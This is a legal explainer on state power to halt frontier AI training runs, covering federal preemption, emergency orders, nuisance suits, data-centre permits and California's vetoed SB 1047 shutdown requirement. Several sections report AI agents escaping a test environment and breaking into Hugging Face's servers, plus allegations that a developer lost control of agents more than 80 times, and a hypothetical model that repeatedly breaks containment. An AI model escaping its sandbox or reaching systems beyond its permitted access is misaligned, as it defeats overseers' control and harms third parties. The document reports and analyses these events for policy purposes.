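# State authority to halt AI training and federal preemption of state frontier AI laws

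## What a training halt is and who could order one

A training halt stops a training run, the computation that sets an artificial intelligence model's internal parameters. In the United States, both the states and the federal government might claim the power to order one. States have general authority to protect people within their borders. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive statute on frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, but none of these laws lets an official order a halt.

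### What the order would stop

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out close to random. Software feeds the model a batch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the software measures the error and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of words, the model can write, program and reason. Developers then continue training the same file by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens the behavior that led to good scores.

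A training run occupies thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. Because chips fail, the software regularly saves copies of the partly trained model. If an official cuts the power, the developer can resume from the latest copy a month later or in a different building. An order to halt training therefore only pauses the run unless it also covers the saved copies.

AI developers and the data centres they use are often in different states. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and uses a very large data centre complex in Abilene, Texas, so the managers and engineers are in California while the chips and power lines are in Texas. A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. On its face, that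 covers a run with only some of its chips in New York, though the wording doesn't settle whether the Constitution lets a state reach that far.

### The 10^26 threshold

All three state laws define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers chose this measure because they wanted to single out the most powerful models before anyone could know what those models would be able to do.

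An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at 40 per cent of it the same cluster needs about 29 days. A cluster ten times larger needs about three. An official who learns of a run only when it passes 10^26 operations may therefore have very little time to act before it ends.

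The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run becomes a frontier model once reinforcement learning adds more than 10^25.

The definition covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that a run in its first week has not yet reached. California and New York address this by defining a frontier developer to include anyone who has begun training and "intends to use" that much computing power. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does not mention intent. The difference hardly matters for a law about publishing documents, but under a law about stopping runs it could determine whether an official may act on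 day three or has to wait until the model exceeds the threshold.

The threshold counts the operations used in training, which is only a proxy for danger. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year from January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A count of operations lets developers tell in advance, but it seems harder for outsiders to verify, since an attorney general would probably depend on the developer's own records.

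### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A duty to disclose requires a developer to give information to the public or the government. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish their protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Reporting an incident does not oblige a developer to stop the training run.

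A duty to have a shutdown capability covers the developer's own equipment and procedures, and does not by itself let a state official order a shutdown. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before it began training a model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training as well as the operation of the model and of any derivatives under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions in which it would use the capability.

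A ban forbids training from the outset, and a licence lifts the ban for those who qualify. New York and Illinois have a filing requirement that resembles a licence, but neither act lists a ground on which the state may refuse a filing. In both states, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement covers little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the rule covers.

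A stop order is a binding command from a government or court to end a training run, which may have been lawful until the order arrived. An official might issue the order directly, leaving the developer to challenge it afterwards, or might ask a judge for an injunction, in which case the judge decides before training stops. For example, a hypothetical state statute might let the attorney general halt training above 10^26 operations at sites in the state, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The choice of official, the threshold, the location and the required finding would each give a developer a different ground for challenge.

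### What the three state laws provide

Illinois became the third state to regulate the safety of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's act has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day the Illinois filing requirement begins. The Illinois duties to publish a safety framework and submit to audits begin a year later.

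None of these texts gives an official the power to order training stopped. Under California's SB 53, the attorney general may sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does provide for injunctive relief, but in its whistleblower provisions, where an employee can ask a court for protection against retaliation. In Illinois, the attorney general may sue for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

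New York came closer to authorizing a halt in the act that became law in December 2025. That version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, let the attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for violations. This power would have been poorly suited to stopping a training run in progress, because the act's main prohibition was on deploying a dangerous model, and its definition of "deploy" excluded training. The legislature replaced the whole article in 2026. The current penalty section, the New York State Legislature's *Violations* (2026), provides only for money penalties.

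In California, at least, the omission fits the law's purpose. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to gather evidence for future regulation without stopping the technology's development.

Besides their frontier AI statutes, states have much older powers over emergencies, public nuisances and utilities. These were written with fires and epidemics in mind, and all three frontier acts leave existing rights and remedies in place. Cities have less authority than states, since California bars new local rules aimed at how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

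### State power and federal power

A state that wanted to stop a training run would rely on its police power, which is its general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of people within its borders. A state needs no specific grant from the US Constitution to use this power. Quarantine is a classic use. An essay published by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a free-market group, argues that it is too simple to treat an aggressive AI law as a quarantine against a newer threat. The police power is broad, but federal authority and the rights of the state's own citizens limit it. A developer fighting a stop order would probably invoke both limits.

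Congress, by contrast, may act only under powers that the Constitution lists, most obviously here the power to regulate commerce among the states. That power almost certainly covers frontier training, because developers buy chips across state lines and sell their products nationwide. However, the anti-commandeering doctrine bars Congress from ordering state officials to carry out a federal programme. Hung (2026) studies a failed federal moratorium on state AI regulation in light of this doctrine and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states and the people the powers not given to the federal government.

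Congress can displace state law, which is called preemption. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that Congress has had to decide whether to preempt state law for one new technology after another over the past century. When courts decide whether Congress has preempted a state law, they try to determine Congress's intent from the wording, structure and purpose of the federal statute.

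Express preemption is the easiest to recognise, because the federal statute contains a clause that displaces state law. For example, a federal statute bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so a state cannot cap the price of a plane ticket. A clause forbidding states to regulate the training of frontier models would displace the example statute in the same way.

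Field preemption can displace state law even without an express preemption clause. It applies when federal law occupies a subject so completely, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that no room remains for state rules, even ones that agree with the federal scheme. For instance, a state cannot issue its own registration cards to foreign residents because Congress has taken over the registration of foreigners. A detailed federal licensing system for frontier training might preempt a state stop order in this way, but a limited reporting law probably would not.

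Conflict preemption applies when no one could obey both the state law and the federal law. For example, federal rules require a generic medicine to carry the same label as the brand-name version, so a state cannot make the generic's manufacturer add a stronger warning. Conflict preemption also applies when someone could obey both laws but the state law would defeat a federal aim. Lawyers call this obstacle preemption, and the example statute could be preempted on this ground if Congress decided that certain training runs should go ahead under federal supervision.

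Congress can also protect state law with a savings clause, a passage in a federal statute listing the state laws that the statute leaves in force. Duke University (2022) cautions in a short guide to preemption that the effect of a savings clause depends greatly on its specific words. A clause that saved "generally applicable" law, meaning law that binds everyone and does not single out AI, might preserve a nuisance suit but not the example statute. States also have some advantage in court. *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019), a primer written for Congress, lists a presumption against preemption among the general principles, although the Supreme Court has declined to apply it where a statute has an express preemption clause.

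Courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce as a limit on what states may do to that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and it is the one a state stop order would have to satisfy today.

### The dispute over who should decide

Lawyers disagree about how the three state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues saw the Illinois act as part of an emerging patchwork. Two days after it was signed, Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three acts as "essentially a national framework". Crowell's description better fits the frontier acts alone, since they share a compute threshold and define catastrophic risk in almost the same words.

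That agreement is about paperwork, though. A developer can satisfy several states with one published safety framework, but if one state stops a training run, the other 49 do not get the model either. The argument for federal control seems strongest here. The R Street Institute's *Congress should lead on AI policy, not the states* contends that computing often needs a single national rule, unlike pig farming, where a farmer can raise some animals to California's standard and the rest to another. The case for state authority starts from the absence of such a rule. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, describes states as regulators of first resort where Congress has been slow to legislate. A state that waits for Congress has no power specific to frontier AI if a danger appears in the meantime.

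The bills before Congress include the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal on transparency, oversight and incident reporting. *Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026), written in August for an advocacy group that supports both state and federal safety laws, cites the Act and warns that the dispute over preemption could derail the whole effort.

A legislator or attorney general who wants a state to be able to stop a training run, or an analyst judging such a proposal, would start by checking whether the state already has a suitable power. If it doesn't, someone has to draft one and then defend it in court against the constitutional objections that apply while Congress has not legislated on the subject. The state may also have to defend the power against attempts by the White House or Congress to take it away. The remaining question is whether the order would work against a developer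 with a saved copy of the model and a data centre in the next state.

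## Powers states already have: emergency orders, lawsuits and control over data centres

An official who wants to stop a training run today has to rely on the state's older, general powers. A governor can proclaim an emergency, and an attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction. State and local agencies also control the land, electricity and permits that a data centre needs. These powers are largely untested against training runs, so predictions about how a court would treat their use rest on older cases.

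### A governor's emergency order

The California Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency in "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". Its examples include fire, epidemic, riot and "cyberterrorism", and it also covers "other conditions" likely to overwhelm any single city or county. The governor must also find that local authorities cannot cope, unless one of them has asked for help. The governor may then use all of the state's police power within the designated area, and the governor's written orders take effect immediately.

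Whether an AI danger qualifies depends on how far it has gone. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit over the incident, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If similar agents were attacking California's hospitals, the peril would already exist and the governor would have a fairly easy case. "Cyberterrorism" fits poorly because no person intended the attack, but "other conditions" would probably cover it.

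Emergency powers are harder to use against a predicted harm. Suppose tests on a half-trained model suggest that the finished one could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody is in danger yet, and a developer would argue that the act requires conditions that already exist. The governor could respond that the act's examples include an earthquake or volcanic prediction. The developer could answer that the legislature meant to cover only the predictions it named.

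Past practice gives some support to a governor who proclaims an emergency early. In December 2024 Gavin Newsom proclaimed one over bird flu, then mostly a disease of dairy cattle, before anyone in California had caught it from another person. However, that proclamation mainly let state agencies hire staff and sign contracts faster, and it closed no businesses. A judge might accept an early proclamation but still reject a stop order based on it.

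New York's Executive Law defines "disaster" in a way that fits AI better, but the governor's powers under it are less suited to halting AI training. The definition includes an imminent threat of severe injury or damage from "any natural or man-made causes", and its examples include a "cyber event". In March 2020 the legislature temporarily let the governor issue directives in a disaster, and Governor Andrew Cuomo used that power to close businesses. The legislature revoked it a year later. The governor can still direct state agencies and can suspend laws that hinder the response, for up to 30 days at a time, but suspending a law does not forbid a company to train a model.

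New York mayors and county executives have a more direct power to issue emergency orders when they find that public safety is in danger. These orders last five days and can be renewed. The statute's examples include curfews and closing places of amusement, and it isn't obvious that the power extends to data centres. Still, on the text alone, a county executive may have a better claim than the governor to halt a training run.

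Litigation over COVID-19 gives the best evidence of how courts would review such orders. In California, a trial judge ruled that the Emergency Services Act did not let Governor Newsom make new law, but a state appeals court reversed that ruling in *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021). It held that the act does allow orders of a legislative kind, and that the duty to end an emergency as soon as possible helps keep this power within constitutional limits.

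Courts ruled against other governments. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 emergency law, 4–3, because it gave the governor legislative power with too few limits. The justices unanimously held that under a second law, from 1976, the governor could not prolong the emergency without the legislature's approval. Wisconsin's Supreme Court voided a stay-at-home order because the state's health secretary had skipped the procedure for making rules. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's attendance caps of 10 and 25 people at religious services, largely because nearby shops faced looser limits.

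A developer has no religious exercise at stake, and courts mostly let ordinary business closures stand. The cases suggest that a governor would be safest with a short-term order limited to one training run, based on written findings and with a set end date. An open-ended ban on frontier training, renewed every month, would much more closely resemble the Michigan orders.

Enforcement could be a bigger problem than authority. Disobeying an emergency order in California is a misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $1,000 or six months in jail. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, although its managers would take the prospect of jail seriously. The governor could also commandeer the data centre, but the state would have to pay the reasonable value of what it took. At an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost the state $4.8 million a day. Neither measure applies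 outside California, so an emergency proclamation there would not stop chips in Abilene, Texas.

### What an attorney general would have to prove

A lawsuit can reach beyond the state's borders because an injunction binds the company. A San Francisco judge with authority over OpenAI could order it to stop a training run in Texas, subject to constitutional limits on one state's control over conduct in another.

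Two California laws let the attorney general sue. The first, public nuisance law, covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as clean water or safe streets. The interference must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The second, the Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in them. Because the law covers anyone who "proposes to engage", the state can seek an injunction before the practice starts.

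The attorney general would probably begin by asking for a temporary restraining order, which lasts days or weeks, and then for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial. In deciding whether to grant the preliminary injunction, a California judge considers how likely the state is to win and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over hazardous waste, the California Supreme Court held that if a law specifically authorises injunctions and the government shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm, and a developer would certainly argue that losing weeks of computing time to its rivals qualifies.

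The state would have more trouble proving a harm that has not happened. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance, but they usually want proof that the injury is highly probable. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a chemical-waste landfill above an abandoned coal mine, although the waste had not yet injured the villagers. The evidence at the 104-day trial included soil measurements and expert testimony on how the ground would sink.

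Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately in that case that a court should require less certainty when the threatened harm is graver. An attorney general would need something like this argument for frontier AI, where the feared event is usually unlikely but enormous. A 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths is, on average, 100 deaths, but a judge who relied on that average would, 99 times out of 100, halt a run that would have killed nobody. The parties would also dispute the 1 per cent, since nobody can measure it the way an engineer measures soil.

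SB 53 may offer a more modest claim, because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework commits a developer to pause training when a model reaches some level of danger, and the developer continues anyway, the attorney general could call that an unlawful business practice and ask the court to enforce the commitment. The judge would have to interpret the framework rather than estimate the odds of a catastrophe. The developer would reply that the legislature chose monetary penalties as the remedy for breaking SB 53, and it might win. The claim also depends on the developer having promised a pause.

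Even a successful injunction has limits. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the civil penalty for intentionally violating an injunction is at most $6,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a month of defiance would cost at most $180,000. The judge can also punish contempt, including with jail. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that commands an act, but not one that forbids an act. An order to stop training would therefore probably remain in force during the appeal, while an order to delete or surrender the saved copies of the model might not.

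### What states have asked courts for

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that each state filed in its own courts, but that the states shared lawyers and large passages of text. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so attorneys general from more than one party want to restrain AI companies in court.

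These are mainly consumer-protection cases. The states allege that OpenAI had no basis for claiming ChatGPT was safe, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants policies covering every AI company.

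Orders that matched those complaints would change what OpenAI tells parents, how ChatGPT treats teenagers and what data the company keeps. They wouldn't stop a training run, and some could require more training. The states object that some models flatter users and agree with them too readily, and developers usually correct this by fine-tuning the model.

The claims over children's data could affect a trained model more directly. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on data they obtained improperly. Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed to such a deletion in a 2021 settlement over facial recognition. A state might seek the same remedy, but the deletion would come long after the training run had finished.

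Iowa's suit bears most directly on training. All the suits raise the danger of "rogue" agents and cite OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face incident, but Bernard and Hendrix found that Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. Developers test models throughout development, and reinforcement learning often puts agents in environments much like those used for tests. An injunction against unsafe testing could therefore slow or temporarily stop a training run, even if the order did not refer to training.

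Florida had sued earlier, in June. Its Attorney General based the case partly on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and asked for equitable relief, which can include injunctions, and more than $50,000 under the act. The case also concerns ChatGPT as a product sold to consumers in Florida.

California went further on November 16 by suing OpenAI over what happens inside its laboratory, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition. The state's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting or removing safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and reports that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is probably the closest a state has come to treating the development of a frontier model as a public nuisance.

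Even so, Bonta is asking for safer development. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. In the complaint, Bonta also praises AI's potential in science and medicine, provided companies develop it safely. A judge who agreed with every allegation could order better isolation of test environments and constant monitoring while letting training continue. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

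Four nonprofits had asked the same court for a real freeze four days earlier. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that they want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new models. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the proposed freeze would bar the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems of November 12, 2026. It would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research towards more capable AI.

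The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own words. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes very badly. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the plaintiffs can avoid some of the dispute among experts. But Amodei's estimate is about AI as a whole, and a judge asked to stop one developer's next model would need evidence about that model.

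Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control failures substantial but the case for the injunction much harder to make. He objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Engineers cannot predict an aircraft's behaviour with complete certainty either, but regulators allow it to fly because the risk can be managed. The plaintiffs would presumably answer that aircraft makers can show how they manage the risk. The proposed line would also be hard to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a half-trained model was going to be more capable than its predecessor. The state frontier acts count computing operations instead, which is at least a numerical test.

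Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must also have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023 by letting an organisation count staff time diverted to fighting the practice, as long as the time wasn't diverted merely to bring the lawsuit. The nonprofits can argue that their work on AI safety meets the test.

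### Land, electricity and air permits

Agencies that control a data centre's access to land or power can hold it up without arguing that AI models are dangerous. A city can refuse to rezone farmland, a utility may lack the capacity for a new connection, and an air regulator can reject an application to burn gas. Such obstacles have slowed the AI industry more visibly than any safety law. The 2025 federal executive order against state AI laws largely exempts data-centre infrastructure from the preemption it calls for.

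Local governments began pausing new data centres before states tried to. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium after residents fought a large project there. Legislators in several states then proposed statewide moratoriums, including one of at least three years in New York. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, to last until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, objecting that it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in Jay.

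Maine's 20-megawatt threshold would have missed some sites capable of frontier training. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip since 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Twenty megawatts would run about 14,000 of them. At 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would pass 10^26 operations in about 200 days, and newer chips would do it faster. Frontier developers want far larger sites so they can finish sooner, but a legislature concerned about training should not assume a power threshold captures all of it.

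Voters have been even less friendly to data centres than legislators have. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states on November 3, 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and Capital B, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained of electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The results show how hard it has become to build data centres, but they're weak evidence that voters want the state to stop AI training.

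The reasons behind a permit decision also matter in court. An air regulator can reject a data centre because of its emissions. If it rejected one because a model trained there might help someone make a weapon, a judge would probably find that the agency had exceeded its authority. If an official cited emissions to hide that motive, the developer could demand the agency's emails to look for evidence of it.

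xAI's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, show how slowly a permit dispute can move. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened the Memphis site in 2024 and powered much of it with gas turbines that had no air permits. The company maintained that temporary turbines did not need them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, counted as many as 35 turbines in the spring of 2025. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15. By then xAI had released Grok 3, which it trained in Memphis, and it released Grok 4 a week later.

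The dispute continued across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI installed more turbines to power a second Memphis-area site. Mississippi regulators allowed them to run as temporary equipment. In 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines, and the civil rights group NAACP sued over turbines that it said were operating illegally. Residents had a serious complaint about air quality, but regulators usually responded by issuing a permit with conditions.

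These powers work much better before a site opens. A moratorium normally stops new applications, but a developer who has done substantial work under a valid building permit generally gains a right to finish. A later zoning change usually doesn't affect existing uses. Utilities must normally keep serving a customer who pays and follows the rules, and a developer with its own turbines can keep some of its chips running without the grid.

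Texas has an unusual power to cut electricity to a working data centre. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers of at least 75 megawatts that connect after 2025 to let the grid operator disconnect them in a severe power shortage. A large training site needs well over 75 megawatts. The disconnection equipment could stop a training run within minutes, but an attorney general has no right to use it over concerns about a model. A legislature that wanted a physical way to enforce a stop order could build on this law, since the equipment would already be in place.

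### A dangerous run discovered on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday, December 7, 2026, an engineer brings California's attorney general credible test results from a training run at a site in the state. The model has repeatedly broken out of its test environment, and the developer has decided to continue the run. The dates below are estimates of the earliest plausible stop, assuming everyone works quickly and no court interferes.

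| Route | Earliest plausible stop | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's emergency order | Tuesday, December 8 | A finding of extreme peril beyond local control, and police or managers willing to carry out the order |
| Temporary restraining order | Wednesday, December 9 | Sworn evidence that the state will probably win and that the harm cannot wait |
| Air-pollution abatement order | About Friday, December 18 | A breach of an air rule or permit, then notice and a hearing |
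| Disconnection by the utility | No date | A ground unrelated to the model, such as a safety fault or unpaid bills |
| Zoning change or moratorium | No date for this run | A new project that still needs approval |

The governor could in principle act on Monday evening, because a written order takes effect immediately. But lawyers would need time to prepare findings that could survive a challenge, and the developer would probably ask a judge by Wednesday to suspend the order.

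California's court rules normally require anyone seeking a restraining order to notify the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. In April 2026, for example, a woman suing as Jane Doe sought a restraining order against OpenAI in a dispute that involved another user's chat logs. She notified the company's lawyers before 10 a.m. on April 9, and her application is dated April 10 (Doe, 2026). The attorney general could likewise give notice on Tuesday and apply on Wednesday. If the judge granted the order, a hearing on a longer injunction would normally follow within 15 days, by December 24, or within 22 days for good cause.

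California's air districts can order a polluter to stop after a hearing, usually with at least 10 days' notice, but only for a breach of air rules. If a data centre's generators comply, the district can't use this power to halt a training run there. A city council could pass an emergency zoning ordinance within the week, but the run would continue in a building that already had its permits.

All of these dates assume an insider with documents. The states had no insider when they began responding to the Hugging Face incident, and their response took far longer. OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. On August 4, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to the company, describing how the agent had escaped through a software vulnerability (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* gives the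 legal basis as possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena 34 days after the disclosure, on August 24. California sued on day 118.

Part of that delay came from difficulty getting evidence. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered California's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. An OpenAI spokesperson called the company's work with Bonta's office constructive. Either way, an attorney general who starts with a subpoena should expect to spend weeks finding out what happened.

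Suppose the run began that Monday on a cluster that needs 29 days to reach 10^26 operations. A restraining order on Wednesday would interrupt it with nine-tenths of the work remaining. A cluster ten times larger would reach the same total on Thursday, about a day after the order.

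## A shutdown requirement in state law: California's SB 1047 and its veto

A court order to stop a training run is of little use if the developer can't stop the run quickly. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have a shutdown capability before they began training. None of the three state frontier acts passed since then requires one. The bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is still the obvious starting point for a legislator who wants to add this requirement.

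### Which models the bill covered

The bill applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model qualified if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the developer reasonably estimated that this computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold could rise only with inflation.

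The cost test could have excluded large models from the bill as computing became cheaper. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour but about $97 million at $1.40, and at the lower price SB 1047 would not have covered the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis of the June draft, that lawmakers might have to change the cost figure themselves if cheap models turned out to be dangerous.

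A company could also create a new covered model, and become the developer responsible for it, by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Below those thresholds, the original developer stayed responsible for the modified model, as Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047*.

The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety after someone else had done so much extra training on it. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, a tiny fraction of the original training data.

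### What a developer would have had to do

Most of the duties would have applied before training began. The developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled attackers, and build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", a term the bill did not define.

The June draft defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the training, the model or the derivatives the developer controlled, and the final text changed this to "all". A developer that could switch off its public chatbot but not its training run would therefore have broken the law. But if a version of the model was already in use, stopping only the training would not, read literally, have been a full shutdown. A legislator who wants to stop training alone should define a training shutdown separately.

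Under the bill, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing in detail when it would carry out a full shutdown. The developer could choose those conditions, but it had to state the protocol's requirements clearly enough for an outsider to check whether it had met them, put senior staff in charge, and follow the protocol as written. It also had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request.

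Shutting down a model without warning could endanger people if a hospital network or an electricity company relies on it. SB 1047 would have required developers carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This risk mostly applies to models already in use, since a model in its first training run normally has no customers.

Before using or releasing the model, a developer also had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from certain crime-like acts by a model acting with little human oversight.

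The bill would have barred a developer from using a model commercially or releasing it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The ban did not apply to training or reasonable evaluation, so a developer could have kept training a model that was too dangerous to release, as long as it took reasonable care.

From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. From 2028, the June draft would also have forbidden the use of a covered model without a certificate from an accredited auditor. The final text required the audit but no certificate, so a bad audit would not by itself have kept a model off the market.

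These duties would not have applied to a product or service where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract, so training for the federal government could have been exempt from some of them.

### A second switch at the data centre

Developers often rent chips from another company, so the bill placed separate duties on operators of large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. Operators would also have had to keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request.

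The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any equipment on which the customer was training or running models. Unless the developer owned its data centre, this would have given a second company the power to shut the model down. A developer has strong reasons to finish an expensive run, whereas a cloud company mainly wants to be paid for its chips.

The bill required the operator only to be able to cut a customer off. It did not say when the operator should do so, and it did not let an official order it. An injunction against a developer could have made a cutoff easier to obtain, because it generally also binds those who knowingly help the developer defy it. A cloud company that had notice of the injunction and kept running the chips would have risked contempt of court.

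Operators faced small penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a $10 million cap on related violations. Their duties, as written, had no geographical limit, so a cloud company with chips in Texas would probably have challenged them under the dormant Commerce Clause.

### Could anyone in California have ordered a shutdown?

California would have needed a court order to force a shutdown under SB 1047. The attorney general could have sued a developer for violating the bill, and a judge could then have issued an injunction. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models, but mainly to approve regulations, including changes to the size threshold.

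Amendments to the bill changed both the court's powers and the shutdown requirement. The legislature amended the bill in March and April, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists further amended versions from May to August. In the early versions, a developer needed the shutdown capability only until it could determine that the model had no hazardous capability. The June amendments removed that exemption, so every developer of a covered model would have had to keep the shutdown capability.

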